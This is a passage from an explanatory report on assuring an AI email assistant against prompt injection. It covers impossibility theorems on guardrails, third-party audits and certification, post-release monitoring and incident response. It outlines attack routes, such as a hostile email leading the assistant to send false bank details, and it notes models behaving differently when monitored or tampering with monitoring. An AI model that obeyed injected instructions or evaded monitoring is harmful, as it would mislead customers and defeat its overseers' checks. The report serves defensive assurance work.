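- An impostor can persuade an employee to change the address on file.
- An email can make the assistant send a customer false bank details.
- A customer's record may contain another person's data because an employee pasted it there.
- A draft can leak data when an employee opens it, if the filter for links and images has a flaw.
- An intruder at the supplier can read the prompts.

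The rule also creates ongoing work for employees. If 0.5% of the 200,000 daily messages came from customers who needed a reply at a new address, they would have to approve 1,000 replies a day.

### The theorem NIST announced in June 2026

NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev presents the proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025). According to NIST, the proof means that some prompt will always get past any fixed set of safeguards. The magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published Vassilev's article in May 2026.

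Vassilev imagines an AI system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy blocks some of the prompts. There are infinitely many of these, because adding harmless words to a blocked prompt produces a longer one. A checker C receives a statement T and a possible proof p, and returns 1 only if T is true and p proves it. The theorem is:

for every checker C there is a true statement T such that C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p

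The proof adapts an argument that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974 as a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

1. Choose a large number n. For a blocked prompt x, let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. T is therefore true for all but finitely many blocked prompts.
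3. Suppose the checker could confirm T for some prompt. A search program could then go through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker says yes.
4. The search program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. If n is a million, that is only 20 bits. For a large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
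5. A program shorter than n bits has now output x, so T is false for x. But the checker confirms only true statements. It can therefore never confirm T for any prompt.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the proof. The statement that the checker can't confirm is about how far a prompt can be compressed, and a filter can block the prompt without that information. Vassilev also defines the set that x comes from as the prompts that the policy blocks, so the proof never produces one that gets through. A simple counterexample is a system that accepts only four fixed commands. The theorem applies to this system, but no prompt can evade its finite set of rules.

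A second version of the theorem covers real systems, which limit prompt length. Its proof includes a case in which T is false, and uses the checker's failure to prove a false statement as support for the theorem. Nobody seems to have published a rebuttal of either version.

The broader claim is still probably right for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject, but the better evidence for it is that attackers keep breaking such systems. For that reason, NIST's advice to keep looking for new attacks, update the defences and limit the damage is sensible.

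Vassilev doesn't restrict the theorem to prompt filters or exempt guarantees about the surrounding software. The paper's list of guardrails includes approval workflows, role-based access control and policy engines, so someone could cite it against the mail company's two rules. The mathematics doesn't support that objection, because a program can enforce the address rule for any email by comparing the recipient with the address on file, without judging what the email means.

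### What other impossibility results leave standing

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) builds on Vassilev's work, and its argument has a similar gap. Hasan proves that, for large n, no sound verifier can prove that an output both complies with a policy and can't be compressed below n bits, then concludes that no verifier can certify every complex output that complies. But a verifier might be able to prove compliance and fail only to prove the claim about compression. For example, a program can check the address rule however complex the email is. Hasan's practical suggestion, that each output should come with its own proof of compliance, doesn't depend on the theorem.

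*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a stronger argument about a different problem, in which an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether each one may run. Pérez-Acle proves that if the gatekeeper never approves an unsafe program and needs checkable evidence for each approval, it will fail to approve some safe ones. One example is a program that looks for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when the paper appeared in November 2026.

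Under the theorem, a gatekeeper can still refuse every unsafe program if it may also refuse some safe ones. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can work if there is a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the hard cases were rare, and the serious difficulty came from programs designed to defeat the gatekeeper.

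CaMeLoT makes this trade by design. It accepts plans only in a limited form of Python without open-ended loops, and treats any permitted loop as if it might run any number of times. A program can then check every path through the plan, but it will reject some safe plans.

The mail company's address rule is even simpler, so none of these limits prevents proving that its code is correct. The proof would no longer apply if an administrator gave the assistant another way to send mail, for example to clear a backlog.

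## Independent assessment and certification

The mail company can check its own address rule by reading the code, but its customers can't, and the company can't inspect its model supplier. Both have to rely on an assessor who has examined what they can't, and the value of the assessment depends on what the assessor could see and who paid for it.

### Who can assess, and what they need to see

With black-box access, an assessor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access includes the weights, and grey-box access is in between. An assessor may also need access to the organisation's design documents, logs, incident reports and staff.

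| Assessor | Access needed | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Code, settings, logs and colleagues | Can look at almost anything | Answers to managers who want to release the product |
| Customer | The supplier's documents, a test account and permission to attack it | Bears some of the loss if the system fails | Sees what the supplier chooses to show |
| Private auditor | Whatever the contract allows, from black-box to white-box | Can have rare expertise | Usually wants the client's next contract |
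| Accredited certification body | Policies, records and interviews | Another organisation checks its competence | Checks only what the standard requires |
| Government institute | Unreleased models, with and without their safeguards | Takes no fee and may know about secret threats | Depends on developers' cooperation and on politics |

An assessor of the mail assistant needs the same access as the company's attack testers, along with the permission settings of the assistant's account.

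Companies worry that assessors will leak their secrets. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or in a secure test environment. Such an environment should also stop the company from watching the tests, because the company could use what it sees to prepare for the next ones.

Qualified assessors are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people to evaluate the safety of the most capable models. Ordinary security auditing is well established, but few auditors know how to judge the protection of model weights or resistance to adversarial attacks.

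### How assessors lose their independence

The company under assessment usually pays the assessor. A contract can set the same fee whatever the result, but the assessor still knows that it may lose the next job if its report is harsh. An assessor that charges nothing can face similar pressure, because a developer can refuse it access to the next model.

Control over scope can matter as much as money. A supplier can have its best-protected product assessed and leave out the one that customers use. It can also choose which reports to publish. Suppose a system has a serious flaw and any one red team has an even chance of finding it. If the supplier hires five teams that work independently, the chance that at least one misses the flaw is

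1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

A supplier that commissions several assessments can show customers only a report that found no problems, even if others did. That report may be honest, so a buyer should ask how many assessments the supplier commissioned and ask to see all of them.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, avoid depending on one client, keep auditing separate from consulting, and wait before taking a job with a company they have audited. They would also prefer audits to be funded by someone other than the audited company, such as insurers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy. They don't recommend a particular funding model because there is little evidence on how well any of them works. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and so could benefit from demand for audits, but their warnings about payment go against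 that interest.

### Certifying the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers an organisation's management system and involves a two-stage audit. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, Stage 1 typically takes one or two days, during which auditors read documents and meet the people responsible. Stage 2 usually follows 4 to 12 weeks later and tests whether the organisation manages its AI risks effectively in practice. LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* adds that the organisation must have completed at least one internal audit and one management review by Stage 2.

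Annual audits follow for the rest of the usual three-year term. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the competence and consistency of the certification bodies themselves, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*. A buyer can check whether a recognised accreditation body has approved the certifier for ISO/IEC 42001.

An auditor might look for prompt injection in the company's risk assessment and ask who is responsible for treating it, but would not normally test the product by sending it a malicious email. Dhiman also points out that, under the standard, what counts as an unacceptable risk depends on the context, the contract or the law. Two certified companies could therefore make opposite decisions about the same risk, provided each followed its own process.

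### Checking controls against a list

The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI programme is based on its AI Controls Matrix. At Level 1, a supplier publishes its own answers to the Alliance's questionnaire, while Level 2 involves an outside assessor. A supplier listed in the STAR registry may therefore have had no outside check. Level 1 is still useful, because a false public answer can embarrass a supplier more than a false private one.

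ETSI designed TS 104 216 for checking conformity with EN 304 223. ETSI was still developing TS 104 216 when it published EN 304 223 in December 2025, so a buyer who receives an assessment "against TS 104 216" should ask which version the assessor used and when it was published.

ETSI's earlier specification for consumer devices, TS 103 701, illustrates how such a check can work. Its conceptual tests compare the manufacturer's description of the product with the requirement, and its functional tests compare the product with the description. For the rule that operators "shall log system and user actions", the conceptual test would be to read which actions the mail company says it logs. For the functional test, the assessor could send the assistant an email that triggers a record search, then check the log for the email, the search and the reply.

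This approach works well for logging because a log entry is either there or not. It would work badly for ETSI's requirement that systems withstand adversarial attacks unless the assessor and the company first agreed on the attacker, the number of attempts and a limit on successful attacks.

### Assessing a system under EU law

Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, most providers of AI for the listed high-risk uses carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The provider checks its quality management system, technical documentation and development process against the Act, including its security requirements, and then signs a declaration. The provider of the recruiter's CV software could complete the assessment without an outsider testing the product's security by attacking it.

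Under the EU AI Act, notified bodies, which are assessors designated by national authorities, are involved mainly in assessing some biometric systems and products that already need a notified body, such as many medical devices. Their certificates last up to four years for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and up to five for AI in regulated products. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The duties for listed high-risk uses start only in December 2027, so buyers are unlikely to see many declarations of conformity for them before then.

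### Attacking the agent

AIUC-1 is closer to what the mail company's customers want, because it certifies a particular agent and includes attack tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and data protection.

Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks:

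1. The vendor chooses which agent to certify, and AIUC's staff look for gaps in its policies and safeguards.
2. AIUC's staff help the vendor close the gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the agent with prompt injections and other threats, and tests for data leaks and unsafe tool calls.
4. An outside auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms.

Sensiba, a firm with provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor, lists production code, configuration, logs and the results of thousands of adversarial prompts among the evidence. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's role as auditing governance, policies, processes and operational controls. According to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a certified vendor, a certificate lasts 12 months and AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months.

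Testing an agent with thousands of prompts and retesting it every quarter provides much better evidence about its security than a management audit, but a buyer still has to ask whether the attacks were adaptive and how many succeeded.

The larger doubt is about independence. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that AIUC writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The vendor picks both the auditor and the scope, and AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". Sigman, who works for Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says AIUC's staff also help fix the product they then test, and presents this as a convenience.

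AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict because they would have to pay for losses caused by the agents they certify. This is a fair argument for losses that lead to insurance claims, but a weaker one for harms that don't, such as years of nuisance calls to a customer whose record was leaked.

Zeltser still thinks the report is useful evidence that somebody tested controls specific to agents. Buyers should check which tools, data flows and model versions it covers, and ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Documents alone can be enough for some of the controls on safety and harm to society.

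### Evaluating a product version

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. The vendor writes a "security target", which lists the threats and the functions that counter them. A licensed laboratory then examines one version of the product in one configuration. The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, and the higher ones require more detailed design evidence and generally testing against harder attacks.

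An evaluation often takes many months. If it takes nine and the supplier changes its model every month, the certificate covers a model that is already nine versions old when issued. Vendors of conventional products can avoid a full re-evaluation after a small change by showing which security functions it affects. Nobody can do this reliably for a language model, because further training may alter any of its behaviour. Design evidence is also harder to check, because a laboratory can trace a firewall rule from the design to the code but can't trace a rule from the design to a model's weights.

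One way to avoid this problem is to evaluate only the conventional code and assume that an attacker controls the model. A laboratory could examine the mail assistant's address rule this way. Its conclusion would remain valid whenever the model changed, but would not cover the wording of the replies.

Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification" for AI. Each certificate would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and any important change would suspend or downgrade it until an auditor had reviewed the change. They admit that the industry hasn't agreed on how large a change must be to trigger this. If the threshold is too low, certificates will be suspended most of the time, and if it is too high, the scheme will have the same problem as the Common Criteria.

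### Government testing before release

Developers in the US and the UK voluntarily give government testers early access to new models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed agencies to create a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. The order doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

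The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the voluntary framework. Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the start date. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the administration declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement with the group.

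A customer therefore can't check what a supplier means by a claim that its model "passed" this testing. The benchmark also measures how well a model can attack other systems. A model could score very low on it, and so not concern the government, yet still follow every instruction in a hostile email.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the threshold and judge models against it, with no outside check for errors. It proposes federally funded research centres as assessors because they don't take money from the developers. That would remove one conflict of interest, but these centres already work for the agencies whose benchmark they would be checking.

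CAISI, which ran the agent-hijacking experiment, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reports that it has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that politics could influence the findings, while others hope for more attention and money. The centre's annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to transfer three of the centre's senior officials.

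The UK's AI Security Institute publishes more about its methods and findings than most government testers, but it depends on American companies. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models before release. The administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure first, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Developers may share their models with the institute again, but the decision does not oblige them to.

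### Graded levels for frontier audits

A third-party audit can range from three weeks with a test account to several years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such audits. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time | Access | Rough cost | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, and some internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice |
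| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, internal documents, samples of logs, and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training, and problems in areas the auditor didn't sample |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
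| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus unannounced inspections and checks on the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026 they recommended AAL-1 for all frontier model developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026, and the two highest levels in 2027 at the earliest, if large investments began soon.

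At the higher levels, the auditor examines the whole company. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer with a well-protected public interface but poorly protected storage for its model weights. An auditor who tested only the interface could give a good report on a company whose weights were easy to steal.

An AAL describes how thorough an audit was, not how secure the company is. An auditor could complete an AAL-3 audit and conclude with high confidence that the company's security is very poor. RAND's security levels describe the protection itself, so a buyer would want to know both ratings.

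### A certificate and a red-team summary

Suppose the model supplier sends the mail company an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a two-page red-team summary. According to the summary, an outside firm attempted 2,000 prompt injections, four succeeded, and the supplier has fixed the causes.

The certificate supports the claim that the supplier has policies, assigns responsibility for AI risks and reviews its own work. It doesn't show that the model resists attack or that outsiders can't read the company's prompts. The mail company should ask:

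- Does the scope include the hosted model that we use?
- Who issued the certificate, and who accredited that body?
- Which of the standard's controls did you leave out, and why?
- What problems did the auditor find at the last annual audit, and which are still open?
- What evidence do you have for the security of your servers, such as an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that covers them?

The summary supports the claim that outsiders attacked some version of the model and that the supplier acted on the results. Four successes in 2,000 attempts is a rate of 0.2%, with a 95% upper bound of about 0.46% if the attempts were independent. That is above the mail company's limit of 0.1%, and it describes the model before the fixes. The checklist for reading a reported rate applies here too, and the company should also ask:

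- Is the version that the firm attacked the one we receive?
- Who chose the scope, and could you change the report before publication?
- How many other firms have tested the model, and may we see their reports?
- Did the firm look for new attacks after the fixes?
- May we read the full report under a confidentiality agreement?

Neither document helps much with the first two branches of the company's assurance case, which depend on its own code. The red-team results are more relevant to the false bank details, which the address rule doesn't prevent, but the company still has to test its own assistant for them.

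If the supplier won't answer, the company can assume the worst about what the supplier is withholding, as Brundage and colleagues recommend auditors do when an auditee refuses access without a good reason. In the assurance case, the unanswered questions remain open defeaters against any claim that relies on the supplier. The company then has to add its own controls, find another supplier or ask its director to accept the risk.

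## Keeping the assurance valid after release

The mail company's top claim lapses after 90 days, or sooner if the supplier changes the model. The company set those limits because its evidence applies to one version of the assistant under one set of conditions. After release, the supplier may replace the model, a colleague may connect a new data source, or a researcher may publish an attack that the testers never tried. Attackers may also send far more than the 20 emails a day assumed in the threat model.

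### Triggers for retesting

The company keeps a register of the versions, settings and assumptions behind each claim, so that an engineer who hears about a change can find the claims it affects. A good starting point is the inventory that Grzelak and colleagues recommend, which lists data, models, controls and systems and how they depend on one another. The register's entry for the fourth branch, on drafts that leak a record when opened, names the mail programs the staff use. If the IT department replaces one, an engineer can find this claim by searching for the program's name.

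Nobody has agreed on when a change should lead to a new test. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, list the question as open. Their report, also known as NIST AI 800-4, draws on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The mail company sets its own triggers:

| Trigger | What may no longer hold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model | Results that depended on the old model's behaviour | Rerun those tests before switching |
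| Someone adds a tool, a data source or a way to send mail | The side claim that no other route exists | Redraw the data-flow diagram and test the new route |
| Engineers change the code, system prompt or settings | The code review, the unit tests, or results that depended on the prompt | Rerun the unit tests and whatever else the register lists |
| Someone publishes a new attack | The assumption that the testers knew the best methods | Try the attack and variations on it within a week |
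| Staff confirm more than 40 attacks a day for a week | The expected loss that the director accepted | Recalculate the limit and ask the director again |
| A record leaks, or nearly does | The claim for that route | Investigate, and after a leak cut off access to records |
| 90 days pass | Results that depended on the testers' skill | Review the whole case and hire new testers |

If the triggers were too sensitive, the team would retest constantly and soon start skipping tests. Evidence from the design reduces the need to retest. The company adjusts its system prompt most weeks, but a new prompt doesn't affect the first two branches because they rest on code.

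### What the company can watch

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. They find only one obstacle specific to security, that a model may behave differently when it detects monitoring. The other obstacles, such as cost and privacy, affect several categories or all of them.

For each message, the mail company can log the email, the prompt, the model version, the draft, the record the code looked up, the recipient and any approval. A few signals in these logs are worth an immediate alarm:

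- The gate in front of the tools rejects a call. The company's code now follows a fixed plan, so this should never happen, and a single rejection points to a fault or to tampering.
- Details of an invented customer appear in outgoing mail. The company can plant such decoy records in its live database. If 1% of the records are decoys, a thief who takes 300 at random has a 95% chance of including at least one. A thief who wants one particular customer's record will probably never touch a decoy.
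- Someone changes a customer's address and asks for the record within a day. Staff can then telephone the customer on the old number.

Privacy limits how much the company can keep. The logs contain customers' letters, so they need as much protection as the database. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that companies may not legally share logs containing personal data unless the people concerned consent, which makes it hard for the company and its supplier to investigate together. The company deletes the full text after 90 days and keeps only versions, times and decisions, so it may lack the text it needs to investigate a leak discovered months later.

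The volume of mail also makes attacks hard to find. If staff read a random 1% of each day's mail, they would read 2,000 messages a day but see an attack only about once every five days, even though 20 arrive daily. Random samples are therefore nearly useless for finding attacks, though they are useful for checking the quality of replies. A detector can choose which messages staff read instead, but it will raise many false alarms.

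The hardest problem is missing ground truth, meaning that nobody knows for certain which messages were attacks and which attacks worked. Research cited by Rao and colleagues found that correct labels for live data are often late, expensive or unavailable. Suppose the assistant faces 1,800 attempts in 90 days and the company sees no leak. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is still about 0.17%, above the 0.1% limit, even assuming the company would have noticed every leak. Monitoring can show that the claim is false, but a quarter with no observed leaks is not enough to renew it.

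### Reports from outside researchers

Ordinary software has an established routine for reporting flaws. OpenClaw's owners, for example, could tell from their version number whether they had the fix for its flaw. Even this routine is under strain. In August 2026 NIST asked for ideas on modernising the National Vulnerability Database, the US catalogue of software flaws. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional ways of managing vulnerabilities.

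Flaws in a model's behaviour usually can't be fixed with a single patch, so a vendor that says it has fixed a prompt injection should give the attack's success rate before and after the fix.

A flaw's severity is uncertain too, because it depends on the product around the model. The same hidden instruction might spoil a summary in one product and cause another to forward confidential files. The flaw may also affect many products, since attacks that work on a strong model often work on others. If a researcher tells only one vendor, the others stay exposed, but publishing the attack makes it available to attackers.

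It is often unclear who should receive reports of flaws in AI systems. One participant in the workshops behind AI 800-4 asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?" Rao and colleagues also cite research that found no central body for reporting these flaws and no infrastructure for coordinating responses to serious ones.

The mail company publishes an address for reports and asks for the exact text of the attack, the date, and the number of attempts and successes. If an attack works 5% of the time, its engineers would need 59 tries to have a 95% chance of reproducing it at least once. A credible report is a defeater that the engineers have to resolve. They also add the attack to their stored tests and send it to the supplier.

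### When an attack succeeds

The company writes its procedure for a leak before release:

1. The engineer on duty cuts off the assistant's access to customer records without asking anyone's permission.
2. The engineer saves the email, the prompt, the draft, the logs and the model version, and asks the supplier to keep its own logs.
3. Staff search other emails and the customer records for the same text, since planted instructions can survive after someone deletes the original message.
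4. The company tells the affected customer and, where the law requires it, the data protection authority.
5. Engineers work out which claim failed and whether the fault lay in the code, the evidence or an assumption.
6. They fix the cause, retest, and revise the case. The director decides whether to restore access.

The revised case records the leak as a defeater, along with the change that addresses it and the new evidence. Customers and assessors who relied on the old version need to hear about the change, especially if a certificate covers the assistant. NIST's general guideline on incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues), likewise recommends that organisations apply the lessons of an incident throughout their risk management.

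The claims for the first two routes now allow no exceptions, so a single leak by either route would refute the claim for that route. If the engineers can't restore the claim, the company has to withdraw the assistant or at least remove its access to records. Staff could not answer 200,000 messages a day without the assistant, so there will be strong pressure to keep it running. That is a good reason to let any engineer on duty switch off its access to records but let only the director switch it back on.

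The professional association ISACA found that 71% of organisations had not run an exercise for AI incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*). Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, suggests the Coalition for Secure AI's incident response framework as a resource for companies that want to update their plans.

### US guidance on incidents

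NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants. In the opening talk, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed dividing incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse or malfunction, and planned separate work on each. A prompt injection that leaks a customer's record counts as an attack.

NIST published the findings in November as IR 8621. NIST's announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists the areas that need more work. NIST's incident guideline by Nelson and colleagues needs an update, and model developers may need new resources to prepare for incidents. Monitoring, collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents also need work, as does the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users. That division matters most to the mail company, which would need its supplier's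 logs in the first hours after a leak. Until there is guidance on this, the contract has to define who is responsible for what.

In October, NIST, NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on a narrower problem, "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The practices run from preparation to reporting, and include limiting an agent's network access, holding drills and building a way to stop an agent quickly. The agencies count an attacker's prompt injection as an instruction, so the mail company's most likely incident falls outside their definition. NSA (2026) nevertheless encourages every organisation that uses SI to adopt the practices,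 and the preparatory ones would suit the mail assistant well.

Parnes (2026) argues in the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents* that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". One of the ten practices does call for coordinating with affected parties, and another includes a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But the agencies wrote the guidance for the organisations that run the agents, and its voluntary practices do not entitle victims to a warning or to help.

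### The supplier replaces the model

Suppose the supplier announces that it will retire the mail assistant's model in 60 days and offers a newer one. The contract lets the company stay on the old version until then, so the live assistant doesn't change while engineers connect the new model to the test copy with invented customers. They go through the register and sort the evidence:

| Evidence | What happens to it | Reason |
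|---|---|---|
| Code review and unit tests of the address rule and the gate | Survives | This code contains no model |
| Test in which a program took the model's place and made the most damaging requests | Survives | The old model took no part in it |
| Attack tests with hostile emails and planted text | Rerun a small set | The installed software might no longer match the design |
| Testers' attempts to talk staff into changing an address | Mostly survives | One new test is needed, because a hostile email might get the new model to write a draft that asks an employee to change an address |
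| Tests of the filter that removes links and images from drafts | Rerun | The new model may write links in a form the filter misses |
| Data-flow diagram and traffic logs | Check again | The new model may come with extra features, such as web search, switched on |
| Attack tests for false bank details | Rerun in full | The model writes the text that does the harm |
| Tests with ordinary email | Rerun in full | The new model may refuse more harmless requests |
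| Measured error rates of the judge model | Measure again | The judge may make different mistakes on the new model's replies |

For the bank details, the testers rerun the stored attacks and also adapt them to the new model, because the supplier may have trained it to resist the stored versions. If the company applies the same limit of 1 in 1,000 to false bank details, it again needs 2,995 attempts without a successful attack.

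Suppose four attacks succeed. The company's main control is a filter that holds any message containing an account number until an employee approves it, but the new model sometimes writes the number out in words, which the filter misses. The engineers extend the filter, and the count of clean attempts restarts from zero. If they haven't finished by the retirement date, the assistant will send only a fixed acknowledgement until they have.

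Once the tests pass, three people sign off. The engineer in charge of the register confirms which evidence carries over, and the lead tester, who doesn't report to the product's manager, confirms the new results. The director who accepted the residual risk for the old model then decides whether to accept it for the new one, using the limit set before the tests. The director's page lists the remaining doubts, including the impostor on the telephone, and a new expiry date 90 days away. The company also tells end-users about the switch before it happens, as ETSI's standard requires.

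A supplier could also replace the model without notice. The company's software checks the reported version once a day, so an untested model could handle up to 200,000 messages before anyone noticed. If the supplier's interface reports the version with every response, the software can check each one and hold any reply from the wrong version. If the check failed, the company would have no current evidence about false bank details.
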